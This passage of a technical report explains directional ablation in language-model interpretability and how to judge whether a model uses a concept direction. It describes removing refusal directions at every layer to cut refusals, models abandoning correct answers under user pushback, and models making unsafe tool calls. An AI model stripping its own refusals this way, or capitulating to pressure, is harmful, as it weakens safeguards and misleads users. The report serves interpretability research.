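# What self-ablation and transfer tests show about whether a model uses a concept direction

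## Concept directions, ablation and what it means to use a feature

Directional ablation is a technique in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained models. A researcher finds a direction in a language model's internal activations that appears to represent a concept, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or the refusal of harmful requests, then deletes that direction while the model runs and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. In self-ablation, the researcher deletes the direction from the model it was found in, and in transfer ablation, from a different model. Researchers treat self-ablation as evidence that a model uses a concept and transfer ablation as evidence that two models share some of the structure behind it, but both inferences need care.

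### Activations as points in a space

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a running vector called the residual stream connects the layers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds the result of its computation back to it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a given layer as the token's input embedding (its starting vector) plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on each token's vector separately. Because layers add to the stream, a later layer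 can restore what a researcher removes by ablation.

An activation with several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, known as activation space. A direction in that space is a vector of length 1. To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point opposite ways. Intuitions from the plane mislead here. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0, so a value of 0.3 is a long way from chance. (Real activations do not spread evenly over the space, which raises the baseline somewhat.)

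Researchers had hoped that a concept might correspond to a single neuron, meaning one entry in the list, before they turned to the idea that it might correspond to a direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this idea for truth by feeding simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, to models of the LLaMA-2 family. They recorded the activation at the end-of-sentence punctuation and plotted the two axes along which the activations varied most. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, true statements separated visibly from false ones. However, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion model and along a shared direction only in the 70-billion model. The direction that separated true statements from false ones therefore depended on both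 the model and the statements.

### Two ways to find a direction

The simplest method for finding a concept direction is difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average activation on examples with it. Dividing the result by its length gives a unit vector.

The other common method trains a linear probe, a linear classifier (often logistic regression) that learns a weight for each entry of the activation so that the weighted sum separates the two sets of examples. The weights form a vector in activation space, which a researcher can treat as the concept direction. The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two classes, whereas the probe comes from optimising a classification objective over all the training activations (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

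A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose activations have only two entries, and the class averages differ by (3, 4). Difference in means gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that within each class the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, with no correlation between them. The second entry differs more between the class averages but is also noisier, so a good classifier gives it less weight than difference in means does. The Fisher discriminant, a standard probe with a closed formula, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance. In this example, that divides each entry of the difference by its variance, which gives (3, 1), or about (0.95, 0.32) as a unit vector. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.82.

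Marks and Tegmark describe the same effect in terms of features. In their example, truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not quite perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the unrelated feature, because the overlap would otherwise interfere with its classifications. This improves the classifier, but the resulting vector no longer points along the truth direction. The difference in means still points along the truth direction if the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false examples.

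The size of the gap varies a good deal in practice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the average cosine similarity between the logistic-regression direction and the mean difference for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. The paper cites this as a reason to prefer logistic regression when classes are hard to separate.

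That preference makes sense for detection, but the evidence leans toward the mean difference for interventions. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions running from a covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference. They tested how well each direction detected a concept and how well it steered the model when added to the activations, using LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the mean difference. In steering for truthfulness, however, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did, at an equal side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. Marks and Tegmark also found that difference-in-means directions had more causal influence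 on outputs than the alternatives they tried.

Sadeghi and Becker explain the pattern with a distinction from neuroimaging between a filter and a pattern. The probe is a filter, a set of weights that extracts the concept while suppressing noise. The mean difference is the pattern, the way activations actually change when the concept is present. In the idealised case, multiplying the Fisher discriminant by the covariance of the activations gives exactly the mean difference. Ablating the filter may leave much of the pattern in the activations. In the example above, removing the mean-difference direction (0.6, 0.8) makes the two class averages coincide, whereas removing the probe direction only reduces the distance between them from 5 to about 2.8. The comparisons in both papers involve adding vectors, not deleting them, so they don't settle which direction to use for ablation. But the distinction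 does mean that "we ablated the concept direction" is an incomplete description unless it comes with the method used to extract the direction.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) includes a third method as a control, which optimises a vector directly for its effect on the model, without using a classifier or class averages. If even that vector fails to change the behaviour, the way the vectors were constructed probably doesn't explain the failure.

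### Removing a direction

Given a unit vector *d* and an activation *h*, ablation replaces *h* with

h' = h − (h·d)d

The dot product *h*·*d* is a number that measures how far *h* extends along *d*. Multiplying *d* by that number gives the part of *h* that lies along *d*, and subtracting that part from *h* leaves the part perpendicular to *d*. For example, if *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (5, 5), the dot product is 3 + 4 = 7, the part along *d* is (4.2, 5.6), and the result is *h'* = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of *h'* with *d* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which confirms that the part along *d* is gone.

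The sign of *d* does not affect the result. With −*d* = (−0.6, −0.8), the dot product becomes −7, the two minus signs cancel, and the answer is again (0.8, −0.6). The vector's original length does not matter either, as long as the researcher normalises it before applying the formula, because (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). In steering, by contrast, the sign determines the direction of the push and the length determines its strength.

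The amount that ablation removes also depends on the activation's extent along *d*. The point (−4, 3) has no extent along *d*, so the formula does not change it. Activations that differ only in their extent along *d* all end up at the same point, so later layers cannot distinguish them.

Ablation sets the extent along *d* to zero, but zero does not always mean that the concept is absent. Suppose the extent averages 3 on ordinary requests and 8 on harmful ones. Ablation changes both to 0, a value that later layers may seldom or never have received during training. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that nothing guarantees the ablated vector lands at a meaningful point in activation space, and that some models produce nonsense as a result. The paper reports this for Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. When a model produces nonsense, the lack of refusals is poor evidence about a refusal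 concept.

Researchers must also decide where to apply the formula. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ablates at one target layer. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the procedure that Arditi and colleagues introduced in their work on refusal, which picks one vector and removes it at every layer and token position. These experiments differ because each layer adds to the residual stream, so later layers can restore a component that was removed earlier. Continuing the example from h' = (0.8, −0.6), suppose the next layer adds (1, 2). The stream becomes (1.8, 1.4), and its component along *d* is 2.2 again. Ablation at one layer leaves that component in place. Ablation at every layer removes it, giving (0.48, −0.36), and repeats the removal at each later layer.

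If ablating a direction at one layer does not change behaviour, later layers may have recomputed the concept. Ablating it at every layer rules out this explanation but can do more incidental damage, because the vector usually comes from a single layer, and at other layers the same direction may carry other information the model needs.

Two technical mistakes can make a researcher ablate the wrong direction. The first is to use a probe's weights without adjusting for standardisation. Probes often train on standardised activations, in which each entry has been rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The weights then apply to the rescaled activations, so *Refit the Probe* divides each weight by its entry's original standard deviation before ablating. If the weights are (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 10, the correct vector is (1, 0.1), whose cosine similarity with (1, 1) is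 only 0.77. The second mistake is to train the probe at one point in the model and ablate at another. At the last layer of one Pythia model (Pythia is a family of open research models), the software returned activations from after a final normalisation step, while the ablation acted before it.

### Three claims about a feature

In this report, "feature" means whatever inside the model corresponds to a concept. A researcher who says that a model "uses" a feature may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last.

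1. The concept can be read from the activations.
2. The behaviour depends on the direction under intervention: deleting or changing it alters what the model does.
3. The direction carries the concept in normal operation, and the model's behaviour depends on it for that reason.

A probe supports only the first claim. For example, a classifier may be able to recover the price range from a network's activations on text about restaurants, even if no later computation uses that information. Ablation provides evidence about the second claim. The third is the one people usually have in mind, and it is what "causal use" means here.

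Marks and Tegmark's city statements show how the second claim could hold without the third. Truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, because true sentences about cities tend to be likely sentences. A direction from that dataset could therefore represent truth, likelihood, or a close association between words such as "Beijing" and "China". Deleting it might well change how the model judges city statements in any of these cases. To address this, Marks and Tegmark added negated statements, where the correlation was negative (−0.63), and a dataset of nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. Without such controls, an ablation result can show that a direction matters, but not which concept it represents.

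Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should settle such ambiguities in advance by naming the estimand, the precise quantity an experiment sets out to estimate. They borrow computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. For refusal, an associational estimand is how well the activations predict whether the model refuses. An interventional estimand is how much the refusal rate changes when a researcher replaces an activation with a chosen value. A counterfactual estimand is what change would have made the model refuse in a particular past run where it complied. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. An interventional result supports the claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not show that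 the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

The paper also calls for authors to state the intervention class (the set of manipulations they allow) and the equivalence class (the set of explanations their evidence cannot tell apart). The second requirement matters for concept directions because a concept may occupy a subspace of several dimensions. In that case, probes trained on different datasets can find different directions that each capture only part of the concept, and deleting one direction tests only that part.

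In a pilot study of how papers phrase their findings, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attributed this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. The count depends on how they mapped verbs such as "encodes" onto the ladder.

Lin and Liu (2026) make a similar complaint. They point out that a probe-and-ablate study assumes that the relevant representation sits in a small part of activation space, that the ablation removes all of the concept, and that the change in behaviour reflects the concept and not something else the ablation disturbed. None of the ten well-known interpretability papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions, and five treated a measure such as an ablation effect or a faithfulness score as causal support without a separate argument.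 A follow-up on 30 papers also found no such section. The audits are fairly weak evidence about the field, because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and the coders of the 30 worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, with low agreement on what counted as a partial disclosure. The list of assumptions does not depend on the audits, however, and each assumption can fail for a real concept direction.

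### Necessity and sufficiency

A direction is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops when a researcher removes the direction, and sufficient if the behaviour appears when a researcher adds it. Both properties are specific to the intervention and the set of prompts. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, and that after ablation at every layer it refuses 12 of the same requests. This suggests that most refusals on those 100 prompts required the direction, given that method of removal. The 12 remaining refusals apparently did not require it. Researchers would need further experiments to find out how the model responds to other prompts or to removal at one layer.

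Sufficiency does not imply necessity, because a network can have several routes to the same output. If either of two directions can trigger a refusal, adding one will produce refusals, but deleting it alone may change nothing. A direction may also be necessary without being sufficient, for example because the model cannot write coherent text without it, and adding more of it will then not produce the behaviour.

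Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific input, and establishing it requires a model of which other quantities stay fixed. Neural networks may be unusually convenient to study this way, because a researcher can run the identical prompt with and without the direction and compare the outputs. But they argue that an intervention also changes how the rest of the network processes its input, so the observed difference may partly reflect the procedure. The nonsense that the RWKV model produced under ablation is an example. The weaker, operational sense of necessity is still useful as long as the claim is reported with the prompts and the procedure.

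### What erasing a concept can establish

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal account of ablation that makes its limits clear. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one, here a neural network. The paper compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where losing an ability after damage to a brain region suggests that the region helps to produce that ability.

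Concept erasure, the ablation of a concept, needs only a simple model with three variables. X is the input, Z indicates whether the researcher has erased the concept, and Y is the output, which depends on both. When Z is 0, the output is the same as the original network's. When Z is 1, the output changes only on certain inputs, where it becomes a degraded behaviour that the researcher has specified. For the concept "dog", the degraded behaviour might be inaccurate captions for images that contain dogs. The erasure succeeds if the ablated network behaves as this model predicts.

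Under the definition, the researcher has to specify which behaviour should degrade and on which inputs, and the ablation has to degrade that behaviour while leaving everything else intact. An ablation of "dog" that also ruined the captions for cars would fail the test, no matter how much worse the dog captions got.

The small model has no variable for the concept itself. Z records only whether the erasure took place, not whether a dog is present, so even a perfect success doesn't show how the dog's presence or absence leads to one caption or another. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept and do not characterise how. A clean erasure strongly supports the second of the three claims and gives some support to the third, because an effect confined to the right inputs is hard to explain if the direction carries something unrelated.

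A transfer test uses two networks instead of one. The direction comes from the donor and is deleted from the target. If their activation spaces differ in size, the vector must first be translated into the target's space with a fitted alignment map. As Sadeghi and Becker note about transferred directions in general, the experiment tests what the direction does in the target, not whether the two models' representations are identical. The two tests therefore raise two questions. When deleting a direction changes the donor's behaviour, how much does that reveal about whether the donor uses the concept? And when deleting the same direction also changes the target's behaviour, is that because both models carry the concept in the same way, or is there a reason specific to the target?

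## What a change in behaviour after self-ablation shows

When ablating a concept direction makes a behaviour rarer in the model the direction came from, researchers usually conclude that the model was using the concept. Most such experiments follow the template set by Arditi and colleagues' 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which took a difference in means, removed it at every layer and counted refusals. Inferring causal use from a lower count requires four premises.

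1. The ablation removed the coordinate, meaning the activation's extent along the direction.
2. The coordinate carried the concept and nothing else that the behaviour needs.
3. The rest of the network handles the altered activations normally.
4. The measure registers the named behaviour, and not incoherence.

If all four premises hold, the ablated and unablated runs differ only in the concept, so the behaviour must have depended on it. Each premise can fail while the others hold, and a large effect doesn't show that any of them holds, because a badly damaged model also loses behaviours.

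### An experiment on giving way to pushback

Language models often give up a correct answer when the user objects to it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction behind this behaviour in eight models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and three from the Llama 3 family (1 to 8 billion). The model answered a trivia question, the user pushed back, and the model answered again. The user expressed simple doubt, cited an authority, showed distress or appealed to what other people think, with five wordings for each type of pushback. A separate language model graded the answers. An episode is a "flip" if the model starts with a correct answer and then commits to a wrong one, and a "hold" if it stays correct. If the model withdrew its answer without giving another, the episode counted as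 abandonment, not a flip.

Aamir and Bin Adil built the direction from activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's second answer. They kept only questions that had produced both flips and holds, subtracted the average hold activation from the average flip activation within each question, and averaged the differences over questions. Without this matching, the direction could separate hard questions from easy ones.

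The direction then had to pass a validation gate, which they had fixed before collecting any data. The gate used AUROC, the probability that a random flip scores higher on the direction than a random hold (0.5 is chance). They left out one question at a time, refitted the direction on the rest, and scored the left-out question's episodes. The AUROC had to reach 0.70 and exceed the mean plus two standard deviations of the AUROCs obtained after shuffling the flip and hold labels within each question. As a positive control, they used the same pipeline to separate prompts with pushback from prompts without it, and the AUROC was 1.000 in every model. Three models passed the gate: Qwen-7B (0.778), Qwen-14B (0.720) and Llama-8B (0.710). Four of the five smaller models exceeded the shuffled-label threshold but fell short of 0.70.

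They ablated the direction at the input of every layer, between its attention and feed-forward blocks, and at its output. They tested only on questions they had not used to build the direction.

Aamir and Bin Adil needed different software for ablation than for their ordinary behavioural runs, because ablation requires hooks, which are pieces of code that intercept activations while the model runs. The two programs often produced different text from identical weights, so the researchers generated both the baseline and the ablated text with the hooked software. The two conditions then differed only in whether ablation was on.

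They also compared only questions that the model answered correctly at first in both arms, because the ablation affected the first answer too. If the ablation had made the model get difficult questions wrong from the start, those questions could no longer flip. If they were also the questions most prone to flipping, the flip rate would have fallen even though the model responded to pushback as before.

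Several episodes share each question, so they are not independent. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore computed confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole questions with replacement 2,000 times. Resampling individual episodes would have made the intervals too narrow.

| Model | AUROC | Gate | Questions | Flip rate without ablation | Change with ablation, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
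| Qwen-7B | 0.778 | pass | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 | pass | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 | fail | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

In Qwen-7B, flips fell by about a quarter. Abandonment barely changed (2.0% to 1.5%), so the model kept more of its correct answers rather than just withdrawing them more often. In Llama-8B, the interval excludes a fall as large as Qwen-7B's, although the hooked software produced repetitive text in 13% of episodes in both arms of that test.

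Qwen-1.5B served as the negative control. Its direction had failed the gate, so a change in behaviour after ablating it would presumably have meant that the intervention disturbs models in some general way. The data do not establish Aamir and Bin Adil's conclusion that the ablation did nothing. The interval includes a fall of 4.8 points, and by a rough calculation the estimates for the two Qwen models differ by only about one standard error. Because the control is a different model, it also can't show what deleting an arbitrary direction would do to Qwen-7B, and they did not try a random direction there.

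They also suggest that the margin by which a direction clears the gate predicts whether ablating it will change behaviour. They tested only three models, too few to establish this, and postponed ablating Qwen-14B, the obvious fourth case, because of the cost. They are more cautious in their main causal claim, which is that the direction is implicated in Qwen-7B's capitulation. About three quarters of that behaviour remained after they ablated the direction.

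### Removing the coordinate

The first premise is the easiest to check, because a researcher can confirm that the activation's dot product with the direction is zero after each ablation site. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projected it out at all 80 layers, so that later layers could not write the coordinate back. If behaviour does fall, it matters less whether later layers write the coordinate back, because its absence before then must still have made a difference.

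Removing the coordinate along a concept direction can leave part of the concept in the activations. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that ablation reduced the separation between activations with and without a concept by 66.3% on average, so about a third of the separation remained. That average excludes cases where ablation failed to reduce the separation at all, which included most concepts in two small GPT-2 models. Claiming that the concept is gone requires a further test, such as training a new probe on the ablated activations. A fall in the behaviour can still be informative after partial removal, as long as the other premises hold.

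### Ruling out generic damage

Models appear to represent many more features than their activations have dimensions, so features overlap and deleting any direction destroys some information. A self-ablation test should therefore compare the ablated model with both the unmodified model and a model that has had a random direction of the same size deleted.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* tested whether ablating a fitted direction made a model's responses less likely to derail, using two halves of the data with 50 completions each. Without ablation, 21 and 23 completions derailed. Ablating the fitted direction reduced these counts to 9 and 5, while ablating a random direction gave 19 and 23. The random ablation changed the wording of 42 and 44 completions, so it did affect the model's output, but it had little effect on how often responses derailed.

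Even so, a random direction is a weak control. In a space of *d* dimensions, it captures on average 1/*d* of an activation's squared length, which is about 0.02% when *d* is 5,120. A concept direction usually captures far more, because researchers find it by looking for a large difference between activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own control, a single random subspace that matched the tested one in rank but not in how much of the activations it carried. Such a control cannot show whether an effect is specific to the tested direction or would occur with any direction the model measurably uses.

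In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) ablated several directions in five models and measured how often each model refused harmful requests. Ablating random directions kept the refusal rate within two percentage points of the baseline in all five models. In Llama-3.1-70B, ablating the refusal direction lowered the rate from 69% to 62%. Ablating the direction of the model's average activation lowered it to 34%, five times the drop, although nobody had proposed it as a refusal direction. Both drops were larger than any change from random directions, so a comparison with random directions alone would have made either direction look specific to refusal.

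*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of adding difference-in-means directions to activations, used stricter controls. It compared real directions with three kinds of substitute: directions of the same length, directions extracted from the same examples by the same procedure but with shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while the shifts from all three substitutes were near zero. Researchers could also use the shuffled-label and equal-disturbance controls for ablation, where the equal-disturbance control would directly address the worry about heavily used directions. The study concludes that the effect was specific to the learned direction, but this doesn't show that the direction is the only representation of the behaviour.

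### Several directions, overlapping effects

A direction can pass every random control and still not be where the model represents the concept. For example, the behaviour may depend on the direction only because information represented elsewhere passes through it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) steered models' descriptions of their own risk-taking and identified twelve "shortcut" directions associated with surface content. Removing the twelve from the model eliminated the steering effect (the median share remaining was −0.11), while removing twelve random directions left it intact (0.99). But removing the twelve from the steering vectors instead left 64–66% of the effect. So most of what the vectors carried lay outside the twelve directions, although it had to pass through them to reach the answer. Without this second test, ablating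 the twelve from the model would have suggested that they carried the self-description.

Another possibility is that several directions overlap. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built eleven refusal directions, each from a different kind of request that a model might decline. These included requests for help with crimes or hate speech, requests that lacked necessary information, requests that required abilities the model didn't have, and requests that treated the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92.

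Despite these differences, adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma's activations at high strength had nearly the same effect. The model refused 92–100% of harmful requests and 93–100% of benign ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For instance, a direction from requests that treated the model as human made it stress that it was not human. At moderate strengths the directions were easier to tell apart, and those based on safety and content policy took effect sooner.

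The eleven single-category directions differed much more under ablation. In Qwen-7B-Chat, ablation removed from under 1% to well over half of refusals, depending on which category the direction came from. In Gemma, none of the eleven removed more than about 14%. A direction built from a mixture of categories had a much larger effect than most of the single-category ones, though the paper's main table and appendix give different sizes for this effect. Joad and colleagues also ablated one safety-derived direction in Gemma and measured refusal by category. Refusal fell to between 0 and 15% for safety and content-policy requests but stayed at 34–45% for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They conclude that the types of refusal share a substantial component but do not all depend on one direction.

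A fall in refusals after ablating one direction does not show which direction was responsible, because ablation also removes part of any direction that is not perpendicular to the ablated one. If two unit vectors have cosine similarity *c*, ablating one reduces the other's component along its original direction from 1 to 1 − *c*². This is a reduction of 25% at a similarity of 0.5 and about 85% at 0.92, the similarity between the hate-speech and crime directions in Gemma. Ablating the hate-speech direction therefore also removes most of the crime direction, and a fall in refusals could be due to either. To separate them, a researcher can ablate only the part of one direction that is perpendicular to the other. However, the geometry does not predict the size of the effect. Although the two vectors are close, ablating the hate-speech direction in Gemma removed 0.4% of refusals, while ablating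 the crime direction removed 14.1%.

### Directions built from the model's own behaviour

The second premise faces a subtler threat when researchers sort a model's own outputs by whether the behaviour occurred and then subtract the averages. Whatever tends to accompany the behaviour goes into the direction as well. In the simplest case, where the effects on the activations add up, the difference in means is

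c + (p₁ − p₀)f

Here *c* is the change due to the concept and *f* is the change due to an accompanying feature, such as a format, a topic or a style. The feature appears in a share p₁ of the examples with the behaviour and p₀ of the examples without it. If 70% of the examples with the behaviour and 40% of those without it are bulleted lists, the direction contains 0.3 times the activation change for bulleted lists. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't reduce this contribution. Testing the direction on similar examples doesn't reveal it either, because the same association holds there, which makes the procedure circular.

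The capitulation study has this problem, and it can be measured. Each question appeared only once with each type of pushback, so a flip and a hold on the same question came from different types in all 1,499 matched pairs across the eight models. Some types also caused more flips than others. In Qwen-7B, 49 questions flipped under simple doubt but not under distress, and only 15 did the reverse. The direction therefore partly reflects the difference between a doubtful message and a distressed one. Testing on held-out questions does not remove the problem, because the pushback sentences were the same.

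Aamir and Bin Adil found signs in the attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, that the direction may partly reflect the wording of the pushback. Heads in the first layer have done too little computation to represent whether the model is about to give in. Yet in Qwen-7B, 57.1% of them separated flips from holds better than their own shuffled-label threshold, against 25.0% in the middle third of the network. As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil built new directions within each type of pushback, which keeps the type constant but lets the questions vary. These directions were broadly similar to each other, but that could be because they share a bias toward hard questions. Comparing them with the original direction is more informative, since the original controls for the question but not the type. Those cosine similarities ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. The direction probably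 detects more than pushback wording, but how much of the 4.8-point effect is due to wording is unknown.

Joad and colleagues ran a similar test of the role of topic. Their prompts covered 18 subject areas, with many of these in each refusal category. They had a language model rewrite the prompts used to build a direction, keeping the subject but inviting a different kind of refusal. They then rebuilt the direction from the new prompts and steered Gemma with it. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited the model's abilities or identity rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewritings toward safety produced smaller shifts, from 26 to between 30 and 33, and the other two did not measurably shift refusals toward the intended kind. Topic is therefore not the whole explanation, at least for these directions.

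One way to avoid this circularity is to sort examples by the input. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the average activation on benign requests from the average on harmful ones, regardless of how the model responded. The resulting direction may represent harmfulness rather than refusal. They also built a direction from the model's responses, by comparing harmful requests it refused with harmful requests it answered. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.69 to 0.86 across the five models.

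### Why zero may be the wrong value

The third premise is about how the rest of the network handles an activation it would not normally receive. Setting a coordinate to zero can produce such an activation because typical activations often lie far from the origin and the usual level of a behaviour is seldom "none", as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* points out.

The alternative is to replace the coordinate with a more typical constant *m*:

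h' = h − (h·d)d + m d

Mean ablation sets *m* to the average coordinate over some reference set of prompts. Affine ablation sets it to the average over examples without the concept. In the earlier example, the coordinate averaged 3 on ordinary requests and 8 on harmful ones. Zero ablation moves the ordinary requests by 3 on average and the harmful ones by 8. Mean ablation over an equal mixture sets the coordinate to 5.5 for every request. Affine ablation sets it to 3, so ordinary requests stay about where they were.

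All three methods give every prompt the same coordinate, so they delete the same information about the prompt, and any difference in their results must come from the constant they use. The RWKV model produced nonsense under zero ablation but coherent text under affine ablation at a single middle layer, so the nonsense came from the choice of zero as the constant, not from the loss of information about refusal.

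The choice of constant can also change which component appears most important. Suppose component A contributes 10 on every prompt, while component B contributes 2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half. Zero ablation changes A by 10 and B by 2, so A will probably look more important. Mean ablation doesn't change A but still changes B by 2, so B looks more important. Later layers may well rely on A's constant contribution, but a component that never varies carries no information about whether a concept is present. Mean ablation is therefore usually the better test for questions about concepts.

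The mean is not always a natural value either. In the example above, 5.5 lies between the two groups, and few real prompts may produce it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component with whichever constant damages the model's performance least. An ordinary ablation does damage partly by removing information and partly by what the paper calls spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later layers false information. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing. The best constant may still cause a little spoofing, so the damage it does is an upper limit on the damage from the missing information.

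Gupta and colleagues made another correction by removing from the refusal direction its component along the model's average activation. The average coordinate along the adjusted direction is zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation become the same operation. In Command-R-7B, ablating the original direction lowered refusal from 68% to 33%, but ablating the adjusted one lowered it only to 48%, so nearly half of the apparent effect went away. In Mistral-7B the correction made little difference (33% against 35%).

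Unnatural activations don't always invalidate a result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range. Roughly, it classes this divergence as harmless if the network processes the altered activation as it would a natural one, and as pernicious if the alteration sets off computation that the model doesn't normally perform. The classification can also depend on the claim a researcher wants to make. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) sets up a test of methods for telling the two apart. The experimenters took real models and added pathways that had no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts, so they knew which interventions were misleading and could score how well each method detected them. Researchers still disagree about how often such dormant pathways produce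 misleading results in practice.

A quicker check is to ablate the direction on harmless prompts and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Arditi and colleagues required a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) below 0.1. When Gupta and colleagues applied this threshold to their five refusal directions, only Command-R's passed, at 0.04. Gemma-3-27B's scored 11.34, so ablating it greatly changed the model's behaviour on requests unrelated to refusal.

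### What the measure registers

Gemma-3-27B also shows how the fourth premise can fail. After its refusal direction was ablated, its text degenerated and it stopped making tool calls, which are structured instructions to outside software, such as a request to retrieve a patient's record. The share of harmful requests on which it made an unsafe tool call therefore fell from 13% to zero, which on its own would look like an improvement in safety. Counting refusals can lead to the opposite mistake, because a script that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" will count nonsense as compliance.

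Researchers can guard against this by screening for broken text before scoring it. Gupta and colleagues did so and did not interpret any condition in which at least a quarter of the outputs were degenerate. The scoring method needs validation too. Joad and colleagues found that a trained refusal classifier agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. In the capitulation study, the grader matched one author's reading on 81% of 200 episodes, all from Qwen-1.5B and Llama-1B.

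How answers are categorized can matter as much as how accurate they are. When Aamir and Bin Adil compared distress with simple doubt in Qwen-1.5B, the odds ratio for flips was 0.41, so distress was the weaker form of pressure. When they counted abandoned answers along with flips, the odds ratio was 1.47, which points the other way but was not statistically significant. An ablation result could likewise change sign if the intervention turned wrong answers into abandoned ones.

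An accurate measure can also cover only part of what the concept's name implies. Researchers usually measure refusal by scoring text, and Gupta and colleagues asked whether the same direction also controls actions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, with matched requests presented both as ordinary chat and with tools available. They also defined 20 forbidden actions that a program could detect. Under standard tool prompts, models made unsafe tool calls for between 10% (Command-R) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the harmful requests that they refused in chat.

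A low coordinate on the refusal direction at the moment of decision predicted unsafe calls fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. To test whether the low coordinate caused these calls, Gupta and colleagues reset it to its value on the matching chat prompt. This stopped 13% of unsafe calls in Llama-3.1-70B, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command-R. It stopped 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the cases that changed, the model made no call. Of the calls that the models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. The direction therefore only partly mediates the behaviour, and it affects whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. The rest of the effect may run through other directions, layers or token positions. The prompts with tools also differed in wording from the chat prompts, so the availability of tools may not be the only cause of the gap.

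In Qwen, ablating the refusal direction raised text refusals of harmful requests from 78% to 94%, while ablating a random direction left them at 78%. The direction clearly affects refusal, but the simple account that more of it means more refusal cannot be right for that model. In Command-R, ablation roughly halved text refusals, which fits that account, but unsafe tool calls rose only from 12% to 18% of harmful requests.

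## Why a concept or a behaviour can survive ablation

A model may use a concept even if ablating the concept's direction changes little or nothing, as is often the case. The ablation may not have removed the concept from the activations, or something elsewhere in the network may have made up for the loss.

### Two copies of the same information

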